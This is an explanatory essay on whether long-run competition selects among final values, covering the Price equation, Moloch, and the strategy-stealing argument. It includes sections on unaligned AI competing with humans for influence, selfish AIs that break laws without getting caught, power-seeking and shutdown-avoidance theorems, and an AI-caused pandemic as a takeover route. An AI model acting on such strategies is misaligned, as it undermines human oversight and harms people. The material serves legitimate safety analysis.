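# Strategy-stealing and whether competition must select among final values

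## What it means for competition to select among values

Selection on values occurs when the mix of values in a population changes because holders of some values gain resources, or copy themselves, faster than holders of others. The idea comes from evolutionary biology, where genes and traits spread in this way. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have asked whether very long competition among people, firms, states and perhaps artificial agents determines what the winners want. Pessimists think it does, and that anyone who spends resources on art, leisure or kindness will end up owning almost nothing. Defenders of the strategy-stealing argument reply that agents with almost any aims can copy whatever works for their rivals, and so keep their share of resources.

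### Final values and means

A final value is something an agent wants for its own sake, while a means is something the agent wants because of what it leads to. Money is the usual example of a means, but many things are both. For example, people enjoy their friends and also find jobs through them.

Suppose one investor wants to endow orchestras five hundred years from now, and another wants to fill a desert with statues of himself. Until they spend the money, they do the same things: save, diversify, hire good managers, and avoid lawsuits. If competition rewards thrift, both thrive while spendthrifts lose ground. So competition can select very hard for thrift without selecting on final values at all. It selects on final values only if wanting orchestras rather than statues itself makes an investor's fortune grow faster or slower.

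People also confuse the competitiveness of workers with the competitiveness of the values their work serves. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about the long-run effects of AI, distinguished the two in a 2025 talk called "Can goodness compete?". When a parent hires a guard for the night, the guard supplies the labour, the parent supplies the values that direct it, and the children are what the parent values. Carlsmith expects human labour to lose almost every contest once machines can do everything more cheaply. But a robot can take the guard's job and still protect the same children for the same parent. So even if humans will be uncompetitive as workers, it doesn't follow that human values will be uncompetitive. That conclusion needs a further argument about who owns the robots and whether the robots do what their owners want.

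### Selection, value drift and persuasion

The mix of values can change even if no group grows faster than another. In value drift, final values change unintentionally over time or between generations, as when the grandchildren of a religious founder run his charity according to their own values. In persuasion, one person changes another's mind, as when a missionary converts a landowner, who then spends the income from the same land on a chapel.

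Biologists have a clean way of keeping such causes apart. *The inductive theory of natural selection* (2014) defines selection as the change that differences in fitness cause, holding the other evolutionary forces constant. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives the split from an identity that George Price devised around 1970. Label each group by the values it has at the start. Let q be the group's share of the population and w its fitness, which here means the factor by which it multiplies, and let w̄ be the average fitness. The group's new share is then

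q′ = q × w / w̄

This new share has a slightly odd definition. It counts everything that descends from the group's original members or holdings, whatever the present owners believe. Now let z be any property one can measure, for instance 1 for someone who holds a given value and 0 for someone who does not. The total change in the average of z is

Δz̄ = Σ (Δq) z + Σ q′ (Δz)

In the first sum, the groups' shares change while each group's values stay fixed, which is selection. In the second, values change along a line of descent. Frank assigns everything other than selection to the second sum, so it includes value drift and persuasion.

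An example from the blogger Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) shows why the split matters. Quiverfull is a Christian movement whose members try to have as many children as they can. Its supporters calculated that if a group making up 2 percent of the population had eight children per couple while everyone else had two, it would make up half the population within three generations. The calculation is right if every child stays, but by the movement's own account, some 80 percent of very religious children leave the church as adults.

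With both figures in the equation, the share of the population descended from the movement rises from 2 percent to about 7.5 percent in one generation, so selection adds 5.5 percentage points. Four-fifths of those descendants then leave, which subtracts 6 points and reduces the movement to about 1.5 percent, assuming nobody converts to it. Its values become less common even though selection strongly favours them. The two terms can also cancel. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) describes a balance in which selection improves a character as fast as transmission from parent to offspring degrades it.

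Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield dismissed the equation as the mathematical equivalent of a tautology. Frank had used the word "tautology" himself, and he agrees that the equation is true by definition, but he replies that much of mathematics consists of putting the same thing in a more useful form. For the question about values, both sides have a point. An identity can't establish whether lovers of orchestras grow rich more slowly than lovers of statues, but it does clarify what someone would have to show to prove it. The first term also includes the effects of luck. If someone strikes oil under the orchestra lovers' land, their share goes up. To claim that competition selects for a value is to claim that its holders would have the advantage again if they owned different land.

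### The share equation

With wealth it is easier to let time run continuously. A group's share is its own wealth divided by everyone's wealth. The growth rate of a fraction is the growth rate of the top minus the growth rate of the bottom, and total wealth grows at the average of all the groups' rates, weighted by their shares. Write g for the group's growth rate and ḡ for that average, and the result is

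growth rate of the group's share = g − ḡ

A group can get richer every year while its share of total wealth shrinks, if the others get richer faster. The ratio of two groups' wealth changes at a rate equal to the difference between their growth rates, regardless of how fast other groups grow.

The same equation shows when competition selects on a value. Multiplying each group's share by its g − ḡ and by its z, then summing over all groups, gives the covariance between growth and z, a statistical measure of how much the two vary together. When the covariance is zero, the mix of values does not change, however fierce the competition. Firms may go bankrupt every day, but if the bankruptcies fall on owners with different values in proportion to their wealth, no set of values gains on any other. Selection also works only on values that somebody already holds, since a share of zero multiplied by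 any growth rate is still zero.

If the covariance is not zero, small differences add up. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth, and one group's wealth grows 0.1 percentage points a year faster than the other's.

| Years | Faster group's wealth relative to slower group's | Slower group's share of the total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1.1 times | 47.5% |
| 1,000 | 2.7 times | 27% |
| 10,000 | about 22,000 times | 0.005% |

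No one would notice a gap this small in a lifetime. Spending slightly more on security, or giving slightly more away, would produce it. This is why people who think about the very long run worry about handicaps that look trivial.

The last row is still somewhat doubtful. Frank points out that the abstract Price equation does not contain enough information to follow a population through many rounds of selection, so anyone who repeats the calculation ten thousand times must assume that the gap stays the same. A lasting gap also requires continued growth. Wealth that grows at 1 percent a year for 10,000 years multiplies by about 10 to the power 43, and it is hard to see what that much wealth could consist of. If expansion ends once someone has claimed everything within reach, growth rates fall to zero and the shares stop changing, unless the owners start taking things from each other. A 0.1-point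 gap that lasted only 300 years would leave the faster group 1.35 times as rich as the slower one.

A one-off loss, unlike a recurring one, does not keep shrinking a group's share of wealth. A group that starts with half of all wealth and loses a tenth of its holdings once drops to about 47 percent and stays there. The long-run effect of any supposed handicap therefore depends on whether it reduces the group's wealth once or every year.

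### Three statements of the worry

The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the worry early and carefully in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He argued against the belief that evolution tends towards higher and more worthwhile kinds of life, and he described two scenarios. In one, minds that run on computers hand over more and more of their mental functions to specialised modules, because the modules do the work better, until a productive and intricate society contains nobody who is conscious. In the other, minds stay conscious but lose everything that makes life fun. Humour, love, games, art and dancing may have helped our ancestors to survive and find mates, but nothing guarantees that they will remain useful for survival and reproduction, and endless drudgery might be more useful. Bostrom thought that under some conditions the only remedy would be worldwide coordination strong enough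 to change which kinds of being prosper.

Alexander's essay gave the worry its popular form. He imagines rats that reach an island full of food and spend their time relaxing and making art until there are as many rats as the island can feed. One sect then gives up art to spend more time foraging. Slightly fewer of its members die in each generation, and eventually no rat makes art. Alexander finds the same pattern in sweatshops, arms races and the spread of farming. Someone discovers that giving up a value gives them a competitive edge, and the rest must follow or disappear. Afterwards everyone competes on the same terms as before, but without the thing they gave up. He names four things that slow this process: spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and voters, and coordination. He expects technology to erode the first three and doubts that coordination will be strong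 enough to make up for them.

The third statement is about AI systems instead of rats. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that AI development meets the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. AI systems vary, later ones resemble the earlier ones that developers copy or build on, and some spread faster than others. Hendrycks expects selfish systems to spread fastest. By "selfish" he means only that they behave in ways that propagate them at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. An AI under the rule "never break the law" has fewer options than one under the rule "don't get caught breaking the law", so companies that use the second kind will tend to win. Even if some developers build altruistic systems, less altruistic ones from other developers will outcompete them. He thinks this could happen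 very quickly, since AI generations might take minutes.

These are arguments about conduct more than about final values. The foraging rats win because of how they spend their days. The lawbreaking AI wins because of what it is prepared to do, and an AI that ultimately wanted nothing except human happiness could decide to break the law too, if it thought the stakes were high enough. Hendrycks makes a decent case that competition will select hard on behaviour. Whether final values go the same way depends on how tightly a value ties its holder to a losing way of behaving. A rat that wants to make art today is in trouble. A rat that could forage now, store up the gains and have its descendants make art later might do fine. (Carlsmith does warn that agents can come to want their means for their own sake, in which case selection on conduct would change final values after all.)

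Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume wholly selfish behaviour. It suggests that niceness would win even if people were 95 percent selfish. A little unselfishness may well help where everyone stands to gain from cooperating, but it helps less against a rival that has nothing to gain. Alexander's essay contains both kinds of case.

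### Waste that everyone regrets, and handicaps in the values

Carlsmith's talk distinguishes negative-sum dynamics from selection among values. A negative-sum dynamic is competition that leaves every participant worse off than some available alternative. In an arms race, for example, two countries might each spend a fifth of their budgets on weapons when neither becomes safer relative to the other and both would rather spend a tenth. His more exotic case is a race to colonise space in which each party uses up most of what it finds in order to arrive first at the next place. *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (Schaeffer, 2025) records the standard remedy from a shorter version of the talk, which is for the parties to foresee the waste and make credible, stable commitments to avoid it. According to Schaeffer's notes, it was "not at all clear" how likely such agreements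 are to succeed. In the longer version, Carlsmith was optimistic about avoiding many of these dynamics.

The other problem is that the content of some values puts those who hold them at a competitive disadvantage. For example, one side may refuse to lie while its rival is willing to. Or the rival may value expansion for its own sake, and so want what everyone else sees as waste. An offer to stop racing does not appeal to a party that likes to race. Carlsmith complains that *Meditations on Moloch* does not distinguish this problem clearly enough from the first.

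By the share equation, a country's share changes only when its growth rate differs from the average. An evenly matched arms race slows both countries and the average equally, so each keeps its half of a smaller total. That loss may be terrible, but it involves no selection on values. If one side has a handicap, it grows more slowly than the average and its share shrinks, even if total wealth is growing fast. The two problems can make each other worse, since a hard race leaves less room for scruples, and a treaty that both sides want may then also protect the more scrupulous one.

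A similar distinction applies to AI. According to Schaeffer's report of the talk, making an AI system pursue good values may slow its development or make it more expensive, and the values themselves may be a separate disadvantage, for example because they forbid certain acts. Better engineering could eliminate the first disadvantage without changing the second.

Carlsmith admits that his task is easy in one respect, because he can pick the rival from all possible value systems, and it would be astonishing if none of them had an edge over ours. The subject here is the narrower question of whether values that people hold, or might come to hold, would lose ground to likely rivals because of the values themselves.

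## The strategy-stealing argument, premise by premise

If saving and expanding wins, people who love orchestras can save and expand too, then pay for orchestras later. The strategy-stealing argument is named after a proof about board games, though it only loosely resembles that proof.

### The proof about Hex

Hex is a board game that the Danish poet and mathematician Piet Hein invented in 1942 and the mathematician John Nash rediscovered a few years later. Two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells. Each player owns two opposite sides of the board and tries to join them with a chain of stones. The game can't end in a draw, because a player can completely block the opponent only by finishing their own chain.

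Around 1949 Nash proved that the player who moves first in Hex can always win. Hex has no draws and no luck, and both players can see the whole board, so one of them must have a winning strategy. If it were the second player, the first player could place a stone anywhere, ignore it, and then follow that strategy as if she were second. If the strategy required a move where her extra stone already lay, she could place another stone anywhere and carry on. An extra stone is never a disadvantage in Hex, so she would win. But both players can't win, so the second player can't have a winning strategy, and the first player must have one.

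The proof requires that both players have the same moves with the same results, and that an extra move never does harm. Chess fails the second condition, because in some positions a player would be better off skipping a turn. Even where the proof works, it doesn't show what the winning strategy is. *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive* (Bodwin and Grossman, 2019) shows that for two simple classes of games, finding the winning move is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time.

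Of this, only the idea of symmetry carries over to competition for the future. If two players are in the same position and one of them has a good plan, so does the other. Hex has two players who take turns, and one of them loses everything, whereas the world has many players who act at the same time, and the question is how much each ends up with. Also, Nash's first player never steals anything, because the proof assumes a winning strategy for the second player only to show that it can't exist. Someone who wants to keep up with a real rival has to work out a good strategy and carry it out, and knowing that one exists is no help.

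### Why selection might ignore values

In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano applied a similar idea to final values. He was responding to people who expect evolution to strip away empathy and leave only self-interest. He argued that anyone who cares about the future has a reason to survive, acquire resources and defend themselves, whatever they want the future to contain. Suppose Christiano wants to fill the universe with happy people and a rival wants to fill it with copies of himself. If Christiano started by making people happy, the rival could take over everything else. So he would first gather resources too, or work with others to stop the rival's expansion, and use his share to make people happy later.

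History doesn't look much like this, and Christiano's essay offers two explanations. The first is that animals, including humans, rarely reason backwards from distant goals, so evolution gave them drives that lead them to multiply and acquire resources without a long-term plan. He thinks organisations that value expansion for its own sake likewise expand aggressively, while others find it hard to expand as a means without compromising their values. The second is value drift. Parents can't choose their children's values, and a foundation can grow only by hiring staff, who slowly pull it back towards whatever the available employees want.

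Christiano thought that machines could remove both obstacles. If people built systems that planned far ahead and passed their goals on exactly, natural selection would favour values that concern the distant future, but would not otherwise discriminate between the systems by their values. A commenter pointed out that this assumes people will build such systems in time and give them the values people now hold. Christiano replied that he expected people to manage it, by which he meant a probability above 50 percent, not 90. The commenter also worried that systems with stable values might be too inefficient to survive against other designs.

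### Taylor's theorem

Christiano's essay gave an intuition, and Jessica Taylor, another AI alignment researcher, supplied some mathematics in her 2017 *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In a unit-sum game, each player chooses an action and receives a share of at least zero, and the shares add up to 1. The shares can depend on everyone's actions and on some fact about the world that the players don't know. The game is symmetric if swapping two players' actions swaps their shares and leaves everyone else's unchanged. A coalition is a set of players who choose their actions together.

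Taylor's main theorem is that a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number greater than 1, can secure an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k if it knows the other coalitions' strategies. This holds whatever the unknown fact is. With k = 100, a coalition of 99 percent of the players can expect at least 99 percent of the total.

The proof is short. Treat all the opponents as a single coalition, and divide the larger coalition into k − 1 groups of the same size as the opponents. Any players left over can do as they like. Each group then follows the opponents' strategy independently, so if the opponents roll dice to pick their actions, each group rolls its own dice. Counting the opponents, there are now k groups of equal size doing the same thing. Because the game is symmetric, they all expect the same share. Call that share m. The shares can't add up to more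 than 1, so

k × m ≤ 1, and therefore m ≤ 1/k

The opponents expect at most 1/k, and the larger coalition gets the rest.

Unlike Nash's proof, this one shows what to do. But Taylor accepted a reader's point that it guarantees the majority only a share in proportion to its size. When a majority's size falls between the fractions in the theorem, it may not get even that. For example, suppose five players each choose red or blue, and those who chose the less popular colour share the whole pot. Two players team up and choose different colours. If the other three all choose the same colour, they get nothing. If they split two and one, the one who differs from the other two shares the pot with a member of the pair. So the three players, who make up 60 percent of the group, can get at most half of the pot.

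Minorities are less secure. Taylor describes another symmetric game in which everyone picks a number from 1 to k, and those who picked the most popular number share everything equally. If a majority coalition chooses a number at random and all its members pick it, an outsider has a 1 in k chance of guessing it. When k is large, 49 percent of the players can end up with almost nothing. They can't steal the majority's strategy, because it works only for a group large enough to decide which number is the most popular.

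The total in these games is also fixed at 1, so the theorem has nothing to say about arms races and other negative-sum dynamics.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano built on Taylor's result in his 2019 essay *The Strategy-Stealing Assumption*. He imagined that an unaligned AI, one that doesn't pursue what people want, controls 1 percent of the world's resources and humans control the other 99 percent. Humans might hope to end up with 99 percent of the influence over the long-run future. They could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If each group gathers influence as effectively as the AI does, by symmetry each should end up with as much influence as the AI.

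This hope rests on Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its holder can decide later what to do with it. Money is fairly flexible, unlike a half-built pyramid. Humans need flexible influence because they don't yet know what they want in the long run.

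Finding an "analogous" strategy requires translation. Humans have no use for an AI's plan for getting paperclips until someone translates it into a plan that leaves humans with influence they can use for other things. In the discussion that followed the essay, Christiano agreed that his assumption takes this translation for granted. He added that an AI working for humans could do it without knowing their ultimate goals, by looking for plans that would help with many different long-term goals.

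The blog essay *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* argues that humans also wouldn't need to match everything the unaligned AI does, only the moves that increase its power. If the AI turns its 1 percent into paperclips, humans lose that 1 percent, but the AI gets no stronger.

### The five premises

The same argument can be made for any group and any final values. It needs five premises:

1. The best way to gain resources does not depend on what their owner will later use them for.
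2. Owners with any values can carry it out at the same cost per unit of resources.
3. The gains stay under the control of the original values.
4. An outcome is worth having in proportion to the share of resources one ends up with.
5. The owner is willing to do what the strategy requires.

To see why shares stay constant, cut the world's resources into N equal units and suppose that one group owns n of them. By premise 1, the same way of gaining resources is best for every unit. By premises 2 and 5, every owner can use it at the same cost, and does. The units then differ only in what their owners finally want, and that has no effect on how well they do. At the end, everything there is belongs to the successors of one unit or another, so the units' shares add up to 1. Since they all had the same prospects, each has an expected share of 1/N. The group therefore expects

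n × 1/N = n/N

which is the share it started with. Premise 3 adds that whoever controls this share still wants what the group wanted. In the terms of the share equation, every group's expected growth rate equals the average, and the covariance between growth and any final value is zero.

Premise 4 relates a group's share of resources to how much the group values that share. If a group would assign value V to having all the world's resources used in its own way, then an expected share of n/N is worth V × n/N to it. This doesn't hold for some values. Someone who wants there to be no torture anywhere won't think that a world with 1 percent of its resources in the hands of torturers is 99 percent as good as a world without them. Premise 4 also affects which strategies people are willing to copy. If the second half of a fortune is worth much less to its owner than the first half, he will turn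 down gambles that a rival accepts.

In each known exception to the argument, at least one of the premises is false. The table lists the premise that matters most for each. "Locusts" are imaginary agents whose only final value is to expand and consume as fast as possible.

| Exception | Premise denied | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Impatience | 5 | Owners who want benefits soon won't keep saving |
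| Attitudes to risk | 4 | Some owners value a small, safe share more than a gamble on a large one |
| Wanting expansion for its own sake | 1 | For Locusts, gaining resources and using them are the same activity |
| Unequal access to aligned AI | 2 | Some owners lack capable delegates that do what they want |
| Values that are easy to specify, measure or spread | 2 | Delegates can serve these values more cheaply |
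| The cost of keeping goals intact | 3 | Successors drift, or their predecessors pay to prevent it |
| Moral scruples | 5 | Some owners refuse to use methods that work |
| Extortion | 2 | A threat works only on someone who cares about what is under threat |
| Values about the whole world | 4 | It matters what other owners do with their shares |

Some of these exceptions also affect other premises. For example, a group that spends resources on preventing value drift has fewer left for other purposes than a group that doesn't, which conflicts with premise 2. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger is concerned that AI may favour values that are easy to measure, so he has proposed a formal definition of when an AI system is neutral between values.

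Premise 2 is demanding even without these special cases. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* points out that a group might not understand its rival's strategy, or might understand it but be unable to carry it out. Suppose one hedge fund earns high returns by training a machine-learning model on old market data. A competitor with no machine-learning engineers gains little from learning this, but it could run the same model if it had the fund's exact code and data. A very skilled competitor might need to know only that the aim is to make money.

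Taylor raised the related problem that the best action often depends on one's circumstances. A landlocked country, for example, gains nothing by copying its neighbour's decision to build a port. It would have to copy the neighbour's method of choosing a plan to suit its situation, and Taylor found it unclear how to infer that method from the neighbour's behaviour. Equal competence therefore probably matters more than spying, because groups that plan equally well can each find a good strategy for their own situation without stealing one.

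### Do different values call for the same means?

Premise 1 is close to what Bostrom (2012) called the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because these are useful for many purposes. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* lists self-preservation, the preservation of one's goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Bostrom found the thesis alarming because an AI with almost any goal might want the resources that humans live on. In the strategy-stealing argument, much the same thesis is reassuring, since people with almost any goal have just as much reason to hold on to those resources.

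In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) criticizes the thesis by separating two claims that Bostrom's statement of it combines. "Goal Realization" holds that having certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of goals. "Goal Pursuit" holds that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue those things. Thorstad argues that the second claim is harder to establish, because agents have many goals at once. Money would help him achieve many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Showing that AI systems will probably disempower humanity requires the still stronger claim that they will pursue power far enough to do so. He concludes that the leading arguments don't establish this stronger claim.

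This may be a good objection to predictions of an AI takeover, but it barely affects premise 1, which needs something close to Goal Realization. Thorstad agrees that money is useful for many goals. His bank example is a case where premise 5 fails. If nobody robs banks, nobody gains by it and shares don't change. But if only some owners have scruples and robbery is profitable, the robbers' share grows. So the scruples that give Thorstad a reason to doubt that AI systems will seize power are also a reason to expect selection on values, unless everyone shares them.

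Thorstad also examines a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues about an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each. If one state leaves open all the kinds of future that another does, and perhaps more, then across all the ways of shuffling any given set of rewards among the states, the first state is more powerful at least as often as the second. A machine that has been shut down has only one state left, so most shuffles favour staying on. Thorstad replies by imagining Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same reasoning implies that most shuffles favour going there. A sophisticated agent would realise that one way of counting sheep is much like another, so the number of states it can reach doesn't reveal much about what it will do.

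Thorstad adds that "power" in this theorem just means being in a good position to achieve one's goals, whether the goal is to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. He intends this as a criticism, but a defender of premise 1 would agree with it, because flexible influence is supposed to serve such different goals equally well. Still, the theorem doesn't prove premise 1, because it relies on shuffling rewards, and nobody acquires their values that way.

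In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests the convergence thesis in another way. He imagines an AI with desires drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices those desires would make rational. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the AI's desires, and allow more choices later, but no general bias towards acquiring resources. For example, an AI that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to build up a fortune first, because that would delay the delivery.

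So premise 1 looks doubtful as a claim about every desire. It looks more plausible for the values people usually worry about losing, such as happiness, beauty or knowledge, since patient people with more resources can generally produce more of these. The milk example also depends on urgency, because an agent that wanted as many milk deliveries as possible over the next million years would have good reason to start by buying cows.

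Instrumental convergence is also not enough to establish premise 1, because two owners might both want resources but need different ones. The orchestra lover needs concert halls, and the statue builder needs a desert. If they can trade, both can invest in whatever grows fastest and later exchange it for what they need. Otherwise, each has to hold the things it will eventually need, and an owner that happens to need fast-growing assets will pull ahead. Premise 1 therefore relies on something like a working market, now and in the future.

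### How much the argument promises

The conclusion is about the expected shares of groups, not the fate of any one firm or family. A group's expected share can also stay constant even if a single winner ends up with everything. Humans have an expected share of 99 percent if they are certain to keep 99 percent, but also if they have a 99 percent chance of getting everything and a 1 percent chance of getting nothing. People who care about avoiding the worst outcome will prefer the certain 99 percent.

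Initial shares matter too. If tyrants own 90 percent of everything when the competition begins, the argument implies that they will keep 90 percent. It gives no reason to think that good values will spread, only that competition won't reduce their share because of their content.

The argument also holds better for large groups than for small ones. A group with 99 percent of resources can act like 99 small groups, but a group with 1 percent can't field the largest army or set the standard that everyone else has to follow. The derivation from the five premises applies equally to groups of every size only because premise 2 assumes that costs per unit are the same for everyone. Where size is an advantage, a small group's share of resources may shrink relative to a large group's even though its values don't make it less competitive.

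Christiano did not think the strategy-stealing assumption is strictly true. In his 2019 essay, he discussed eleven ways it could fail but concluded that it is a good approximation. He also described making it true as a research goal. Some readers drew the opposite conclusion from much the same list. They pointed out, for instance, that an unaligned AI could start a pandemic that hurts humans far more than it hurts the AI, and that humans are bad at coordinating.

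Who is right depends partly on how long the competition lasts. Suppose humans start with 99 percent of resources, but scruples and the effort spent on alignment make their wealth grow one percentage point a year more slowly than the AI's. After ten years they still have 98.9 percent of resources, and the assumption looks nearly accurate. If the gap persists for a thousand years, their share falls below half a percent.

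## Patience: values that care about the near term

One fortune may grow more slowly than another simply because its owner spends more of it. An investor who wants to endow orchestras five hundred years from now can save as much of his wealth as any rival. A concert-goer who wants to hear an orchestra next winter also knows that saving makes fortunes grow, and she could steal the investor's strategy. She would then keep her share of wealth but miss the concert she wanted the money for.

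Economists measure willingness to wait with a discount rate, the percentage by which an agent values a benefit less for each year it is delayed. At a rate of 1 percent, a benefit a hundred years away counts for a little over a third of the same benefit today. At 3 percent, it counts for about a twentieth. Some discounting is instrumental. Anyone who expects their bank to fail has a reason to spend their money now, whatever they want it for. By contrast, pure time preference, which means caring less about a benefit just because it comes later, is part of an agent's final values.

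People differ a lot in how patient they are, even when they have much else in common. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, by the economist Philip Trammell (2024), cites a survey of donors in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. Of the 377 people who answered a question about their pure rate of time preference, 44 percent reported a rate of zero and 10 percent reported at least 5 percent a year.

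### From patience to wealth

Suppose an agent lives on its wealth W, which earns a return r, and plans for an unlimited future. It discounts at rate δ and has logarithmic utility, which means that every doubling of its spending adds the same amount of satisfaction. If it is already spending c at time t, one more unit of money spent then adds satisfaction of

e^(−δt) / c

That unit costs only e^(−rt) in today's money, because savings grow in the meantime. Under the best plan, a unit of today's money buys the same extra satisfaction at every date, since otherwise the agent could gain by moving money from one date to another. It follows that the cost in today's money of the spending at time t is proportional to e^(−δt). Over the whole future, e^(−δt) adds up to 1/δ, so the rate of spending right now must be δ times the agent's wealth. The agent faces the same problem again at every later date,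 so the rule never changes:

c = δW, and therefore growth rate of W = r − δ

If two agents start with equal wealth and have discount rates of 1 percent and 3 percent, the ratio of the patient agent's wealth to the impatient agent's grows at 2 percent a year. After 100 years the ratio is e², or about 7.4, and the patient agent holds about 88 percent of the total. After 500 years the impatient agent holds less than 0.01 percent.

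The return r cancels out of this comparison, but it does affect whether the impatient agent's own wealth grows or shrinks. If r is 5 percent, the agent is more than seven times as rich after a century as it was at the start. If r is 2 percent, it has lost nearly two-thirds of its wealth. Either way, it has carried out the plan it likes best. The two agents' spending over all time has the same present value, but the impatient agent does more of it early.

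### Ramsey's conjecture and Becker's proof

In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), Frank Ramsey conjectured that if families discount the future at different constant rates, society will eventually divide into two classes. The thrifty will have everything they could want, and the rest will live at subsistence level.

In *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, Becker (1980) proved a version of this for an economy in which households live forever, earn wages, and can't borrow against their future wages. Each extra unit of capital produces less than the one before, so the return falls as households save, until it equals the discount rate of the most patient household. That household then has no reason to save more or less. The return is too low to make saving worthwhile for the others, so they run down what they have. In the long run, the most patient household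 owns all the capital and the others live on their wages. In models that allow borrowing, impatient households end up with even less, because they also commit their future income to repaying debt.

Falling returns make the result more extreme. With a constant return, as the economist Takashi Hayashi points out, every household with a low enough discount rate grows rich without limit, and only the others grow poorer. When the return falls as capital accumulates, all but the most patient households eventually grow poorer.

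Becker's result also implies that the end of economic growth would not by itself protect the impatient. Even if nobody could create more wealth, owners who wanted to consume now could sell land to those willing to wait, so shares of wealth would keep changing.

The proof depends on a fixed set of dynasties whose discount rates never change. If people become less patient as they grow richer, concentration can stop before one household owns everything. Bouché and Pakhnin's *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* adds newcomers who arrive with no wealth and whom existing households don't count as heirs. In this model, Ramsey's outcome is possible, but so is a stable one in which less patient people hold part of the capital. This may be closer to how societies have worked so far, since each generation includes new impatient people who haven't yet spent their wealth.

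### Paying for the present once

Christiano's 2019 essay treats impatience as a much smaller problem. He accepts that people have many preferences besides long-term influence, but he separates their long-run preferences from the rest. In effect, each agent divides its resources once, spends one part on the present, and invests the other as well as any competitor could.

In his example, humans own 99 percent of resources and an unaligned AI owns 1 percent. If humans devote a tenth of their resources to the long run and the AI devotes everything, the human long-run fund is 9.9 percent of all resources and the AI's is 1 percent. The AI then has 1/10.9, or about 9 percent, of the influence over the long-run future. Both funds grow at the same rate after that, so the AI's share rises no further.

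The two models disagree about what happens to the invested part. In Christiano's model nobody draws on it for present purposes again. In the saving model, the agent applies the same discount rate to whatever it has left, every year. A human family could behave in either way. If the parents put a tenth of their wealth into a trust that their children can't touch, the loss is a one-off. If the children inherit the money and also spend nine-tenths of it on themselves, the human fund falls from 9.9 to 0.99, about level with the AI's. If the grandchildren do the same, the AI has 91 percent. (These figures leave out growth, which multiplies both sides equally.)

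Whether the loss compounds therefore depends more on whether people can bind their successors or their future selves than on how much they care about the present.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who often debates AI safety with Christiano, called his treatment of the problem "too glib". If people decide, after enough reflection, that they should have given the long run far more weight, even a one-time loss could deprive them of much of the potential value of the universe. The size of the loss depends heavily on how much people set aside for the long run. If they set aside a hundredth of their resources instead of a tenth, they would have only about half of the influence from the start.

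Christiano replied that he does worry about people not understanding or caring about the long-term future. He was particularly concerned that some would hand resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. That is worse than spending the resources on a party, because it also makes a competitor richer.

Dai also argued that an AI which respects its user's short-term preferences will defer to the user's mistakes, and so lose to rivals that plan further ahead. Christiano replied that by "short-term preference" he meant something like "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". An AI with this instruction could invest patiently for an impatient owner. But it would still have to hand over the money when the owner asked, so such an AI helps only owners who want to save but struggle to.

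### When donors share a cause

In the saving model, each agent pays for its own pleasures. Trammell's paper is about people who fund the same public good, so each benefits from what the others spend. Selection for patience works faster in this case than in the saving model.

Suppose two donors support the same orchestra, with equal budgets, logarithmic utility, and discount rates of 3 percent and 1 percent. In the early years the impatient donor spends more than the patient one thinks sensible, so the patient donor gives nothing and invests. The impatient donor then spends even faster, because she knows the patient one will take over when her money runs out. Trammell's formulas imply that she pays for everything for about 31 years and then has nothing left. Her money would last about 46 years if both donors had to commit to a spending schedule at the start without seeing the other's. If they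 were instead saving for separate private purposes, the patient donor would have only about 65 percent of their combined wealth after 31 years.

The impatient donor benefits from this by her own standards, since she gets lavish early concerts and someone else pays for the later ones. Trammell calls this a first-mover advantage. The game has other equilibria, including some that both donors would prefer, but they rely on promised rewards and punishments. Only the simple pattern, in which one donor stops as the other starts, matches how the donors would behave if the game had a distant but definite end.

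In this case, one donor ends up with all the remaining wealth, but both donors want the same thing, so that wealth still serves the same cause.

Trammell has also defended waiting as practical advice. In *How becoming a 'patient philanthropist' could allow you to do far more* (2020), an interview with Robert Wiblin and colleagues, he argued that donors who invest can give more later and with better knowledge, and that these benefits outweigh the risks, including the risk that the law won't let them wait.

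### What holds savers back

In the United States, donors can put money in a donor-advised fund, an account reserved for charity, and decide later where it should go. A bill introduced in 2021 would have required these funds to pay out sooner. Trammell calculates the cost of a minimum spending rate to a patient owner. By his formula for private spending, someone with a 1 percent discount rate who had to spend as if it were 3 percent would give up about 59 percent of their wealth to escape the rule. For a small patient donor among large impatient ones, the cost approaches the donor's whole budget, because the rule moves their spending from years when nobody else will pay to the present, when there is already plenty of money.

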